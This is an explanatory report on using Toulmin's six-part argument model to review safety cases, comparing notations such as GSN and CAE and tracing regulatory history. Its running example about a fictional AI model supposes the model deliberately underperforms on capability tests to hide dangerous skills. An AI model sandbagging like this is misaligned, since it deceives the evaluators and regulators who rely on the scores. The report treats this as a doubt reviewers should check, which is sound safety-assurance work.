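# Toulmin-style argument structures for reviewing safety cases

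## What a safety case is and the six parts of an argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The organisation that builds or runs the system writes the case, someone independent reviews it, and a regulator or a company's board uses it to decide whether the system may go ahead. Britain has long required safety cases for nuclear plants, and has required them for offshore oil and gas platforms since the early 1990s. More recently, researchers, governments and AI developers have begun to work out what a safety case would look like for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models.

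Much of the vocabulary for analyzing such arguments comes from the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), he divided an argument into six parts: claim, grounds, warrant, backing, qualifier and rebuttal. Engineers later based safety case formats on this division, and reviewers can use the parts to look for what a developer has left unstated.

### Who writes it, who reviews it and what it decides

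The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) regulates Britain's nuclear sites. *Safety cases*, its guide for inspectors, assigns ownership of the safety case to the "dutyholder", the organisation legally responsible for the site. Contractors may do much of the analysis, but the dutyholder must be able to understand the case, act on it and run the plant according to it. The site licence requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and periodic reviews of the case by the dutyholder. ONR would not expect more than ten years between reviews without a robust justification.

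The operator writes the argument in a safety case, even though it has the most to gain. Peter Wilkinson, then an Australian offshore safety official, gave the usual reasons for this in *Safety Cases* (2002), arguing that only the operator knows the installation in enough depth and that a regulator can never be there all the time. The regulator's job is to challenge the analysis, and it can prohibit the activity if the case has serious shortcomings. In the system he described, acceptance also binds the operator, who commits an offence by running the facility in any way other than the accepted case describes.

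Wilkinson thought most of the benefit of a safety case came from writing it. While preparing its case, one operator noticed long stretches of pressure relief pipework with no emergency shutdown valves, and spent about £6 million fixing the problem. The story is believable, but Wilkinson worked in these regimes and offers no comparison with platforms that had no safety case. He also reported that well-run installations sometimes submitted poor safety cases, and that poor installations sometimes submitted cases that made them look better than they were. A reviewer who reads only the argument will miss both problems, which is why regulators also inspect the installations.

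Safety cases are a type of assurance case. In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2015) identifies the explicit argument as the new element in assurance cases: guidelines and standards essentially specify the evidence to produce, and an assurance case adds the reasoning from that evidence to a claim about the system. "We ran the best available tests" describes only what the developer did. In a safety case, the developer must also explain why the test results mean that the risk is acceptable.

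### From nuclear licensing to frontier AI

Safety cases developed mostly in response to accidents. In 1957 one of the plutonium production piles at Windscale, in the north of England, caught fire. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*, the fire led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and to a nuclear inspectorate. Under a 1965 Act, a plant needs a licence before it operates, and Wilkinson notes that one of the standard licence conditions requires an adequate safety case.

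The chemical industry came next. In 1974, several tonnes of cyclohexane escaped from a chemical plant at Flixborough after a botched modification, and the explosion killed 28 people. An expert committee drew up a national strategy for major hazards. Before Britain could turn it into regulations, another chemical disaster, at Seveso in Italy in 1976, prompted a European directive. British regulations followed in 1984 and required manufacturers to write a safety report with their own assessment of what could go wrong. Wilkinson calls this a new and radical approach for its time.

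The offshore oil industry did not adopt safety cases until after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in July 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry made 106 recommendations. The first was that regulations should require operators to submit a safety case for each installation (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). The rail, car, aviation, medical device and defence industries have since adopted safety cases in some form.

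The nuclear industry has used safety cases the longest, and its approach is still changing too. In June 2026 the nuclear regulator, ONR, replaced two older guides with a single one. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) states that the aim is to make safety cases documents that people use to run a plant safely again, after complaints that they had turned into regulatory paperwork.

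The fullest early proposal for frontier AI came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a process in which the developer produces the case, an internal or external reviewer assesses it, and decision-makers use it to make choices such as whether to release a model. In nuclear power, the reviewer is ultimately a regulator with legal powers, whereas in frontier AI the reviewers and the board may all belong to the company that wants to release the model, unless someone arranges external review.

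Buhl and colleagues also distinguish a safety case from the safety frameworks that several AI companies have published. A framework is a company-wide policy, typically a list of dangerous capabilities with thresholds and promised precautions. A safety case concerns one system. Showing that the developer followed its own framework is not enough, because the case must also justify the framework by explaining why a system below the thresholds is safe enough. Their illustrative sketch requires the yearly probability of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths to be below one in ten million. They do not claim that a case based on the sketch would be sound.

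Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases make systems safer, although practitioners mostly think well of them.

### Toulmin's six parts

ONR asks for a clear trail from claims, through arguments, to evidence. It lets the dutyholder choose the notation and tells inspectors not to insist on a particular one. The arguments include everything that connects a test result to a statement about safety, and an unsupported assumption is easiest to hide there. Toulmin's scheme divides this middle step into separate parts.

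Toulmin presented his model as an exchange between someone who makes a claim and someone who challenges it. Hitchcock and Verheij (2006) go through the exchange in order in their *Introduction* to a volume of essays on the model. The exchange begins with a problem in the form of a question. In Toulmin's example, the question is about the nationality of a man called Harry, and the speaker answers with the **claim** that Harry is a British subject.

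The challenger asks, "What have you got to go on?" The speaker replies that Harry was born in Bermuda. This fact is the **grounds**, which Toulmin originally called data.

A challenger may accept that Harry was born in Bermuda and still ask, "How do you get there?" The answer is a **warrant**, a general rule that justifies the step from the fact to the claim. Here, the warrant is that a man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject. Another fact about Harry would not answer the question, because the challenger wants to know why facts of that sort support claims of that sort.

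"Generally" leaves room for exceptions, so the speaker should not state the claim flatly. The **qualifier** marks the claim's strength, as in "*presumably*, Harry is a British subject." The **rebuttal** names the circumstances in which the rule would not hold, for example if both his parents were aliens or he has become a naturalised American. Toulmin's challenger asks no separate question about either part, because the warrant introduces both. A reviewer can ask "How sure are you?" about the qualifier and "Unless what?" about the rebuttal.

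The remaining question, "Why do you think that?", does appear in the original exchange. It challenges the rule itself, and the answer is the **backing**. For Harry, the backing is the statutes on the nationality of people born in British colonies.

Grounds and answered rebuttals are easy to confuse. Suppose the speaker adds that Harry's parents were not aliens. *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence* (Verheij, 2009) quotes Toulmin's explanation that this fact and Harry's birthplace are both relevant, but in different ways. Birth in Bermuda creates a presumption that Harry is British. The fact about his parents creates no such presumption on its own, since most people on earth have parents who were not aliens where they lived. It only rules out one way the presumption could fail.

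### Why premises and conclusion were not enough

Logicians had long divided arguments into premises and a conclusion. Toulmin accepted that analysis where it fits, but he thought it fits few of the arguments people actually rely on. He illustrated this with an example that looks like a textbook syllogism: all of Jack's sisters have red hair; Anne is one of Jack's sisters; therefore, Anne must have red hair.

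Toulmin observed that the premise about the sisters' hair can mean two things. It can mean that somebody has checked each sister and found red hair, which is backing, or that we may take any sister of Jack's to have red hair, which is a warrant. When the backing includes Anne and describes what everyone can see now, the conclusion merely repeats part of it, and Toulmin called such arguments analytic. But people seldom argue about what is in front of them. Usually the check took place some time ago, and Anne may since have dyed her hair or gone white, so the argument needs a "presumably" and an "unless". Toulmin called such arguments substantial, and he thought nearly all practical arguments were of this kind.

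Toulmin also observed that an argument from grounds and warrant to claim can usually be made formally valid. An argument from grounds and backing to claim usually cannot, since rearranging the text of a nationality statute and a birth record will not produce the sentence "Harry is British". Anyone can make an argument valid by writing down a strong enough warrant, but all the doubt then moves to whether the warrant is true. For example, "If a model fails this test it is harmless; this model fails the test; so it is harmless" is valid but not reassuring, because it gives no support for its warrant.

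Toulmin's layout lets the presumption that someone born in Bermuda is British stand until there is reason to think that an exception applies. The older scheme can in principle handle exceptions by writing them into the premises, so that anyone born in Bermuda is British provided that his parents were not both aliens and that he has not naturalised elsewhere. But the list of exceptions must then be complete, and the speaker must show that none of them applies before the conclusion follows.

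Safety cases start from the opposite presumption to the one in the Harry example. According to Buhl and colleagues, a system counts as unsafe until the developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe. The developer, not the challenger, therefore has to resolve any open rebuttal. A safety reviewer can use Toulmin's parts of an argument without adopting his presumption.

What counts as good backing depends on the subject. Toulmin compared three warrants of the same form, which let us take a whale to be a mammal, someone from Bermuda to be British and a Saudi Arabian to be a Muslim. The first rests on a system of classification, the second on law and the third on statistics. Hitchcock and Verheij report that this has worried philosophers, because if each field sets its own standards, nobody outside the field seems to be in a position to object to them. This is a practical matter for external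 review of AI. Nuclear engineers can point to decades of operating experience and validated computer codes, but Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the methods for frontier AI safety cases were still at an early stage. Developer and reviewer may therefore have to settle what good backing would be while they argue over whether the developer has any.

Toulmin was arguing against his fellow philosophers and wasn't writing for engineers. Philosophers were hostile at first, but lawyers, psychologists and American teachers of speech and debate were more receptive, and researchers in computer science and artificial intelligence followed. His ideas reached safety cases late, mostly in the 1990s, when researchers in Britain began to draw safety arguments as diagrams. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) says that all notations for safety arguments build on Toulmin's work, including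 Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and Claims Arguments Evidence (CAE), the basis of the newer method Assurance 2.0. He says Toulmin's approach naturally suits safety cases because nobody can prove with certainty that a real system is safe, so most safety arguments are of the "presumably, unless" kind.

### A running example: model M

The rest of the discussion uses the simple argument below, which is invented and concerns a fictional model M. Its form is fairly common. Buhl and colleagues call it an inability argument, which claims that the system poses no unacceptable risk because it could not cause serious harm even if it tried. For much more capable systems, they expect developers to need other arguments, such as that safeguards work.

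| Part | The challenger's question | Model M |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What are you saying about M? | Model M cannot give significant help to unskilled cyber attackers. |
| Grounds | What have you got to go on? | M scored below a human apprentice baseline on a task suite. |
| Warrant | How do you get there? | The suite represents the skills an attack needs. |
| Backing | Why do you think that? | A study compared the tasks with real attacks. |
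| Qualifier | How sure are you? | Very probably, for four months, with current tools. |
| Rebuttal | Unless what? | M underperformed on purpose, or better tools raise its score. |

The baseline is the score of people starting their training in computer security on the same tasks. "Tools" means the software around a model that lets it run commands, search, keep notes and try again after a failure. The qualifier refers to tools because the same model can score quite differently with different ones.

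The qualifier here is more specific than "presumably" was in Harry's case. It gives a degree of confidence, an expiry date and a condition. The date and condition answer part of the second rebuttal in advance, because the developer no longer stands behind the claim once the four months run out or better tools appear. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues similarly allows a margin for a year of expected gains from better tools and prompting, plus some further training, and it requires a new safety case once the model has used the margin up.

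The two rebuttals challenge different parts of the argument. If M underperformed on purpose, its low score tells us little about what it can do. That removes the reason for thinking M cannot help attackers, but does not show that it can. Hawkins calls this kind of challenge undercutting, and reserves "rebuttal" for evidence that the claim itself is false, such as a failure that has happened even though the system's makers said it could not. A log of M guiding a beginner through a real break-in would be a rebuttal in this narrower sense. This report follows Toulmin in using "rebuttal" for both. Better tools fall somewhere in between, because the old score would still be accurate but would be a poor guide to what M can do next month.

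Like the information about Harry's parents, a check that M performed as well as it could on the tests would rule out a rebuttal but add nothing to the grounds. Without test scores, a developer would have no argument, however many such checks it had.

The example also has a gap, which is easier to see in the table than it would be in prose. The warrant connects the suite with real attacks, but nothing in the table connects scoring below an apprentice with being of no significant help to a beginner. Apprentices know more than beginners, so a model that does worse than an apprentice when it works alone could still be very useful to a beginner. The developer needs a second warrant for that step, and the study offered as backing does not supply one.

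The hope is that laying out the six parts of an argument will make its gaps visible. But an example built to have a visible gap doesn't show that the method helps reviewers with a real document and a deadline. They might have found the gap without it, or they might fill in all six parts and assume that the argument is therefore sound.

Two people might also assign the same sentence to different parts of the argument. Specialists disagree about what a warrant is. Among the contributors Hitchcock and Verheij introduce, Lilian Bermejo-Luque takes it to be a conditional about the particular case, while James Freeman takes it to be a general law. James Klumpp, who teaches argument, reports that his students have great difficulty telling grounds from warrants when they must write each as a sentence, and he proposes using "warrant" only as a verb. If a developer lists "the suite represents the skills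 an attack needs" under grounds and a reviewer looks for it under warrant, they may misunderstand each other, or the reviewer may wrongly record it as missing.

There are two questions to check against the evidence. The first is whether laying out an argument in these parts helps outside reviewers find faults they would otherwise miss, or mainly gives them a checklist. The second is whether the developers who write safety cases and the people who review them fill in the parts in the same way.

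## How safety case notations express the six parts

Safety case authors rarely use the word "warrant". They use a notation, usually GSN or CAE, so a reviewer has to translate its elements into Toulmin's terms. Claims and grounds are easy to translate. A warrant may have its own box, share one with something else, or appear in the text accompanying the diagram, and qualifiers often have no box.

### Goal Structuring Notation

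GSN comes from the University of York. The *GSN Community Standard* (2021) defines it, and a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British association, maintains the standard. A safety case writer states a claim as a *goal* and supports it with further goals, until each rests on a *solution*, which is a reference to evidence. A *strategy* can sit between a goal and the goals beneath it. *Context*, *assumptions* and *justifications* attach from the side.

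A strategy, which looks like the natural place for a warrant, describes an inference without giving a reason to accept it. Astah's *Model Elements in GSN*, part of the manual for a drawing tool, defines a strategy as a description of "the nature of the inference" between a goal and its supporting goals. In a worked example about an insulin pump, Hawkins argues that the pump is adequately safe by dealing with each identified hazard in turn. This works only if the list of hazards is complete, and his first diagram doesn't include that claim. He then challenges his own argument and adds a missing hazard, an allergic reaction to the pump's materials.

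The justification box could hold the missing reason. According to SCSC, authors use it to explain why they consider a claim or strategy acceptable. Adelard, the consultancy that developed CAE and whose software also draws GSN diagrams, describes it more narrowly as the reason for adopting the strategy. "We argue hazard by hazard because the standard requires it" would fit Adelard's description, but it gives no reason to think the pump is safe.

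Backing is harder to place. When SCSC translates GSN into SACM, an exchange format for assurance cases, a justification becomes a claim marked "axiomatic", meaning that it is accepted without argument. Yet *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) treats confidence in a conclusion as depending on the justification as well as the premises. A safety case writer who wants to back up a warrant can turn it into a goal, though it then looks like another premise, or write a separate confidence argument and attach it to the diagram at what GSN calls an assurance claim point.

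Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) has a better place for rebuttals. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) lists among the changes "dialectic", a way to draw challenges to an argument. A challenge can target any element, according to the formal GSN vocabulary published by fortiss, a German research institute. It can even target the arrow between two elements, as Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby note in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (2024). This is useful because the arrow is where the unstated warrant would be.

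GSN has no element for Toulmin's qualifier, a word such as "presumably" that expresses how sure the speaker is of a claim. Hawkins says that "adequately" qualifies his claim about the pump, and he defines the word in a context box, but it describes how safe the pump is supposed to be. An author can be almost certain that a pump is adequately safe or merely suspect it.

### Claims Arguments Evidence and its blocks

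In CAE, the author puts an *argument* box between a claim and its support, and writes there why the support is good enough. Rushby says CAE differs from GSN mainly in emphasis. GSN users concentrate on the structure of the diagram, while CAE users concentrate on the text that justifies each step, which can be long. A CAE argument is therefore a better place to record a warrant than a GSN strategy, as long as somebody reads the text.

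*Building Blocks for Assurance Cases* (Bloomfield and Netkachova, 2014) derives five standard argument types, or blocks, from the structure of real cases. They are decomposition, substitution, evidence incorporation, concretion (making a vague claim precise) and calculation (working out one value from others).

In a decomposition, the author splits a claim into claims about parts, such as components, hazards or operating modes. Rushby gives the example of a system that is safe in the air, on the ground and in transition between them. It is safe overall only if it has no other modes. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) adds that the property must carry over from the parts to the whole, a condition that is easier to miss. Suppose the developer of model M splits an attack into stages and shows that M gives a beginner only a little help at each one. M could still give the beginner significant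 help with the attack as a whole.

Evidence incorporation is the step from a document to a claim about its contents, for example from a test report to "the tests exercised every part of the code". Substitution replaces one claim with another, so the author might then move from the claim about the tests to "the program contains no unreachable code". Bloomfield and colleagues call the first claim *measured* and the second *useful*, and keep them in separate boxes so that a reader can accept the measurement and still question the interpretation.

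Separating them can also expose a badly worded measurement. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, an analyst argues from "the system passed N tests" to a claim about reliability. But almost any system will eventually pass N tests if failures between passes don't count. The analyst rewrites the claim as N successive demands without a failure, and no failures at any other time. M's developer could make the opposite mistake by reporting only the run in which M scored lowest.

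Conditions such as "there are no other modes" go into a *side-claim*, which the author draws beside the step. Logically, a side-claim is one more claim that has to be true, but its purpose is to justify the step. That makes it the closest thing in CAE to a warrant, though the argument box is another candidate. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes the arguments themselves as "bridging rules" and side-claims as extra justification or assumptions. Toulmin also described warrants as bridges, so on that reading the warrant is in the argument box and the side-claim is closer to backing.

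### Assurance 2.0 and Trust-IT

Assurance 2.0 keeps the boxes of CAE and adds stricter rules for filling them in. The subclaims and the side-claim together should logically imply the claim above them. If this isn't possible, *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) advises flagging the step as inductive, meaning that the support is strong but not conclusive, and giving it special care. Reasoning that many cases need, such as what makes a testing campaign trustworthy, goes into separate documents called theories, which other people can check and reuse. A theory is roughly a warrant with its backing.

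Assurance 2.0 also has a box for doubts, called a *defeater*, which can point to any other box. A qualifier has to be written into the claim, for example as "the probability of failure on demand is below one in ten thousand" or "with 95% confidence".

Only Trust-IT, a method developed by Janusz Górski and colleagues in Gdańsk, has a box named "warrant". Cyra and Górski (2011), in *Support for Argument Structures Review and Assessment*, say that they adopted Toulmin's model "in a fairly straightforward way". An argument strategy supports each claim, and each strategy has a warrant that justifies the step from the premises to the claim. The premises are facts, assumptions or further claims. A warrant can have its own supporting arguments, which serve as backing. Trust-IT also has a counter-argument strategy for rebutting a claim.

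Cyra and Górski illustrate the method with a system that gives people personalised health services. Two arguments support the claim that the information from the system's devices is reliable. The first is that the devices and the transmission channels are both reliable. The second is that the devices conform to the European Medical Devices Directive and that conformity implies valid information. If the channels are unreliable, so is the information, but if the devices don't conform to the directive, the information could still be reliable, because the devices might work well without meeting it.

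Cyra and Górski therefore classify warrants by what happens when a premise fails. Under some warrants the claim becomes false, under others the argument no longer supports the claim, and under others the claim loses only part of its support. A reviewer could similarly ask M's developer whether M beating the apprentices would have shown that M was dangerous, or only that this argument no longer worked.

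Trust-IT has no qualifier box either. An assessor grades the warrants and premises, from "for sure" down to "lack of confidence", and software combines these into a single grade for the top claim. So the reviewer supplies the qualifier, whereas in Toulmin's exchange the speaker does.

| Part | GSN | CAE | Assurance 2.0 | Trust-IT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Goal | Claim | Claim | Claim |
| Grounds | Solutions and supporting goals | Evidence and subclaims | Evidence and subclaims, with measured and useful claims kept apart | Facts, assumptions and subclaims |
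| Warrant | *Poor match:* a strategy names the route, and a justification may or may not give the reason | Argument text, often with a side-claim | Side-claim and written justification | Warrant |
| Backing | *Poor match:* a separate confidence argument | Evidence under a side-claim, or argument text | Evidence under a side-claim, or a theory | Arguments under the warrant |
| Qualifier | *No slot:* wording of the goal, or context | *No slot:* wording of the claim | *Poor match:* wording of the claim, and a flag on inductive steps | *Poor match:* a grade that the assessor adds |
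| Rebuttal | Challenge | *No slot* in the basic form | Defeater | *Poor match:* a counter-argument targets the claim, and not obviously the warrant |

### Model M in GSN and in CAE

A fairly typical GSN version of the argument about M would contain these elements:

- **Goal 1:** Model M cannot give significant help to unskilled cyber attackers.
- **Context:** The next four months, with current tools.
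- **Strategy:** Compare M with apprentices on a suite of attack tasks.
- **Justification:** The suite represents the skills an attack needs.
- **Assumption:** M did not underperform on purpose.
- **Goal 2:** M scored below the apprentice baseline.
- **Solution:** The test report.

This version can be read at a glance, and it clearly shows the time limit and that the developer has only assumed M tried its best. It leaves out "very probably", and it also leaves out the study comparing the tasks with real attacks, because the justification has nothing beneath it. The gap between M doing worse than an apprentice and M being no help to a beginner is still there, but it is harder to notice than in the six-part table, because "Compare M with apprentices" sounds like a reason and every box contains something sensible.

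In CAE, with small steps and side-claims, the same argument starts from the evidence and works upwards:

- **Evidence:** The test report.
- **Measured claim, by evidence incorporation:** M scored below the apprentice baseline on the suite.
- **Useful claim, by substitution:** M is worse than an apprentice at the skills an attack needs. *Side-claim:* The suite represents those skills, and M performed as well as it could.
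- **Top claim, by substitution:** For the next four months, with current tools, M cannot give significant help to unskilled cyber attackers. *Side-claim:* A model that is worse than an apprentice at these skills cannot give a beginner significant help.

The gap is now a sentence that a reviewer can disagree with. The comparison study also has a place, beneath the side-claim about the suite, so a reviewer can see that it does not support the side-claim about beginners. But the assumption that M tried its best has become half of a longer sentence, and "very probably" is still missing.

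The CAE version makes the gap easier to see largely because it reaches the top claim in two substitutions. A developer could have used only one, with the side-claim "comparison with apprentices is a suitable measure of the risk", and the gap would be as well hidden as in GSN. Likewise, a careful GSN author could have written the sentence about beginners as a separate goal. The notation makes some omissions easier to see, but the author still chooses how large each step is.

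### Three kinds of defeater

A reviewer who doubts the argument about M can challenge different parts of it. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of defeater, following eliminative argumentation. In this method, authors build confidence in a claim by raising doubts about it and removing them one at a time.

| Kind | What it attacks | Example for model M |
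|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | In a trial, beginners who used M broke into twice as many test machines as beginners who did not. |
| Undermining | The evidence | A software fault stopped M's commands from running in a third of the tasks. |
| Undercutting | The step between them | M may be able to explain an attack to a beginner that it cannot carry out alone. |

Each kind needs a different response. If the trial result is right, the claim is false, and a better argument won't change that. The software fault requires the developer to rerun the tests. If M can teach what it cannot do, even perfectly run tests would not show that M is harmless.

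Other papers classify defeaters differently. Bloomfield and Rushby's 2020 paper has only two kinds, and its "undercutting" kind includes having too little evidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also has two, and uses "undercutting" for any reason to doubt a claim except a reason to believe the opposite.

Even with the three-way scheme, deliberate underperformance is awkward to classify. If the developer's evidence is "M scored 40%", the evidence is accurate, and the suspicion that M underperformed on purpose undercuts the step from its score to its ability. If the evidence is instead "M can solve at most 40% of the tasks", the same suspicion undermines the evidence itself. Two reviewers who understand the problem equally well could therefore label it differently.

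The 2024 report by Bloomfield and colleagues avoids some of this by letting a defeater point at any box without specifying the kind of attack. It does distinguish *exact* defeaters, which simply deny the claim they point at, from all others, which it calls *exploratory*. The claim in an exploratory defeater can be as vague as "I think there's something missing here".

Someone must then investigate the doubt and record the investigation as a small argument under the defeater. If the doubt proves unfounded, it can stay in the case as commentary for later readers. If it proves valid, the developer must change the argument, and perhaps the system, unless everyone judges the flaw small enough to accept as a residual risk. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the reasons and assumptions behind each defeater, especially when the developer dismisses it, so that a reviewer can check whether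 the dismissal was fair.

An open doubt makes the claim it affects "unsupported", not false, and this status spreads upwards to the top claim. For example, a bad test suite doesn't show that M can help attackers. Inferring that from "if the suite is good, M is harmless" would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent, since the conditional doesn't cover the case where the suite is bad. But for a release decision, "unsupported" may be as bad as "false", because the burden of proof is on the developer.

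### Should every step be valid?

Toulmin allows a warrant to license a step that may still fail, as in the argument about Harry. Rushby thinks it "unfortunate" that this view influenced the pioneers of assurance cases. In logic, people can check whether a conclusion follows without knowing the subject, and anyone who accepts the premises of a valid argument must accept its conclusion. Rushby thinks Toulmin gave this up because he was interested in fields such as ethics and aesthetics, where people may not agree on the premises. That seems a little unfair, since Toulmin's best-known example is about nationality law, and its uncertainty comes from exceptions, not disagreement.

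In 2015 Rushby still accepted that assurance arguments are inductive, and wanted logic adjusted to accommodate them. By 2020 he and Bloomfield were asking for reasoning that is "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". In symbols, each step should have the form

side-claim ∧ subclaims ⊃ claim

where ∧ means "and" and ⊃ means "implies". The uncertainty then lies in whether the subclaims and side-claims are true, and the developer can look for evidence about each of them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies this to a sketch of a safety case for an AI model. Three of its subclaims together don't entail the claim above them. With a side-claim added, the step needs only two elementary rules: if several statements are each true, they are true together, and if A is true and A implies B, then B is true. But using CAE doesn't guarantee that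 the author has got each step right.

M's argument is a fair test because it has one doubt that suits each side. In Toulmin's style, the developer might write that a model worse than an apprentice will *generally* be no great help to a beginner. This sounds reasonable, and "generally" already allows for most objections. To make the step valid, the developer has to drop "generally" and write that no such model can help a beginner significantly. That is hard to believe, because a textbook cannot break into a computer at all, yet beginners learn a great deal from textbooks. The demand for validity clearly helps here, because it gives the developer a reason to run a different test, perhaps comparing beginners who have M with beginners who don't.

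It helps less with deliberate underperformance. The valid version needs the side-claim that M performed as well as it could, and a low score is no evidence for that, since a capable model hiding its abilities would also score low. The developer can investigate, but some doubt will probably remain. Bloomfield and Rushby would let the developer accept that doubt as a residual risk if it is small enough. The finished argument then amounts to "M cannot help, unless it underperformed on purpose, which we think unlikely", where the "unless" clause is a rebuttal in Toulmin's sense.

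Bloomfield and Rushby more or less concede this. They describe the premises of an assurance case as reasonable or plausible rather than certain, and the conclusion as no more certain than the premises. The later report on defeaters says that an assurance argument is close to a proof but not equivalent to one, because it may include doubts that people have decided to accept. The qualifier "presumably" therefore still applies, but to the premises instead of the step from them to the conclusion.

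Toulmin lets a claim stand as a presumption while a doubt about it is unresolved, whereas in Assurance 2.0 a recorded doubt blocks the top claim until someone refutes the doubt or accepts the risk. The Assurance 2.0 default seems clearly better for a system that could cause serious harm.

But it only applies to doubts that somebody has written down. The software for Assurance 2.0 restores Toulmin's presumption by treating every argument step as sound unless a defeater points at it. Bloomfield and colleagues considered having assessors tick a box for each step they accepted, but preferred defeaters because a defeater records why a step is unsound. The drawback is that a step nobody has examined looks the same as one that three experts have approved.

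Strict validity also takes work, and Bloomfield and Rushby don't expect it early in a project. An author can attach an unsupported side-claim that reads "something missing here" as a reminder. M's developer could do this for the step from apprentices to beginners. In 2020, Bloomfield and Rushby reported "some success" in training several groups of engineers and managers, but gave no measurements.

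### Warrants and unstated premises

A warrant written as a side-claim looks like one more premise. Hitchcock (2002) argues in *Toulmin's Warrants* that textbooks that treat warrants as a kind of premise have misunderstood Toulmin. A claim follows *from* its grounds and *in accordance with* a warrant, which also covers other cases of the same kind.

This choice of words affects what people write in the "warrant" box. Someone who looks for an unstated premise wants whatever is missing from this particular argument. The weakest premise that makes M's argument valid is "if M scored below the apprentices, then M cannot give significant help". A developer who writes that under "warrant" has a valid argument with every box filled, but the premise only repeats the step that the challenger was asking about, and nobody could find evidence for it without studying M itself.

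Toulmin never explained why a warrant has to be general. Hitchcock suggests the reason is that a general rule can have support independent of the case at hand. For example, a reviewer can test the rule "Models that score below apprentices on this suite cannot significantly help beginners" by checking whether any other model scored below the apprentices and still significantly helped beginners.

Looking for a missing premise also encourages people to expect a single right answer. Hitchcock's example is the argument that marijuana should be legal because it is no more dangerous than alcohol, which is legal. The rule behind it could be that anything no more dangerous than alcohol should be legal, that anything no more dangerous than some legal thing should be legal, or that marijuana should be legal if it is no more dangerous than something legal. Any of these rules would justify the step, and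 we can't tell from the argument which one the speaker had in mind.

M's argument has the same problem. One reader might write a warrant that covers only this test suite. Another might write that a model worse than trained people at any dangerous task cannot significantly help untrained people with it. The second warrant would cover biological weapons as well as cyber attacks, and would need far more backing. Both readings fit the argument, but comparing the readers' answers would show a disagreement.

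Hitchcock concludes that warrants usually don't belong in a diagram of somebody else's argument, because the analyst would have to add things the author never wrote. He would have the analyst wait until the evaluation to ask whether any justified rule would license the step. With a safety case, though, the reviewer can often ask the developer, "How do you get there?" Even James Freeman, who wanted to drop warrants from the analysis of written arguments, accepted that this question works in a live conversation. So it makes sense for the developer to write the warrant down. If that warrant fails, the reviewer can still ask whether a better one is available.

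Frans van Eemeren and two colleagues made a stronger complaint, that in practice grounds and warrants are "totally indistinguishable". Hitchcock tested this on 50 arguments drawn at random from the English-language books in a university library. In 49 he had no difficulty finding a general rule and telling it apart from the grounds, although the rule was sometimes hard to put into comprehensible English. This is good evidence against the complaint. But Hitchcock, an expert, did the sorting himself and reports no second reader, so we can infer little from his test about whether a developer and a reviewer would agree.

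His rule of thumb suggests one way they could differ. He treats anything an author explicitly offers in support of a claim as grounds, unless the text indicates that it works as a warrant. If "the suite represents the skills an attack needs" appears in a test report next to M's scores, it counts as grounds under that rule. But in the CAE diagram, the same sentence is a side-claim, which a reviewer would reasonably call a warrant.

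## How a reviewer works through an argument part by part

A reviewer has to find the argument in a safety case before judging it, which can take a while. The safety case for an air traffic control system may run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025, *LLMs as Judges*). Reviewers have also had less guidance than authors. Spriggs (2019) observed in *Sufficient Assurance?* that many talks at the Safety-Critical Systems Club had covered how to present assurance, but none had covered how to receive it. A few people have nevertheless published procedures for reviewers.

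### Kelly's staged review

Tim Kelly, who developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) at York, published a staged review procedure in 2007. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 2* (2018) reproduces it, and Yu and colleagues report that the GSN standard still uses the procedure.

The reviewer first needs to understand the argument. If the safety case is in prose, the reviewer marks its claims, evidence and assumptions with coloured highlighters, then works out which evidence supports which claim and writes in the missing cross-references. The working group suggests redrawing the argument in GSN as an "acid test" of whether the reviewer understands it. Because redrawing can add a warrant the developer never wrote, it would be sensible to show the developer the drawing before criticising the argument.

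The reviewer next checks the argument's form, looking for circular arguments, unsupported claims and evidence with no clear role. Software can do some of this checking. The reviewer then asks whether the author has written down enough for a reader to follow the argument, and may demand a definition or an explanation of a step before continuing.

Each stage depends on the one before it and is easier than the one after it. A reviewer who gets stuck at one stage may as well stop there, since an argument can look weak only because its author expressed it badly. The drawback is that both sides may use up their time on presentation. The working group says this happens when reviewers have to do "industrial archaeology" to uncover the argument.

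In the last stage, criticism and defeat, the reviewer asks whether the support is strong enough for the claim. Kelly's procedure lists six things to consider, which apply to model M as follows:

- **Coverage:** M's test suite might leave out some of the skills an attack needs.
- **Dependency:** Two test reports that relied on the same faulty software are little better than one.
- **Definition:** The conditions on the claim might be too narrow to be useful. The working group's example is a system that is safe on Tuesdays.
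- **Directness:** A record of the developer's good testing practices is weaker evidence about M than M's own scores.
- **Relevance:** The developer might have tested an earlier version of M.
- **Robustness:** A score just below the apprentices' is less reassuring than one far below it, other things being equal.

Other things may not be equal, though. If M had the best tools anyone could find and scored just below the apprentices, that might be more convincing than a much lower score with poor tools. The working group makes the same point about pessimistic and optimistic assessments.

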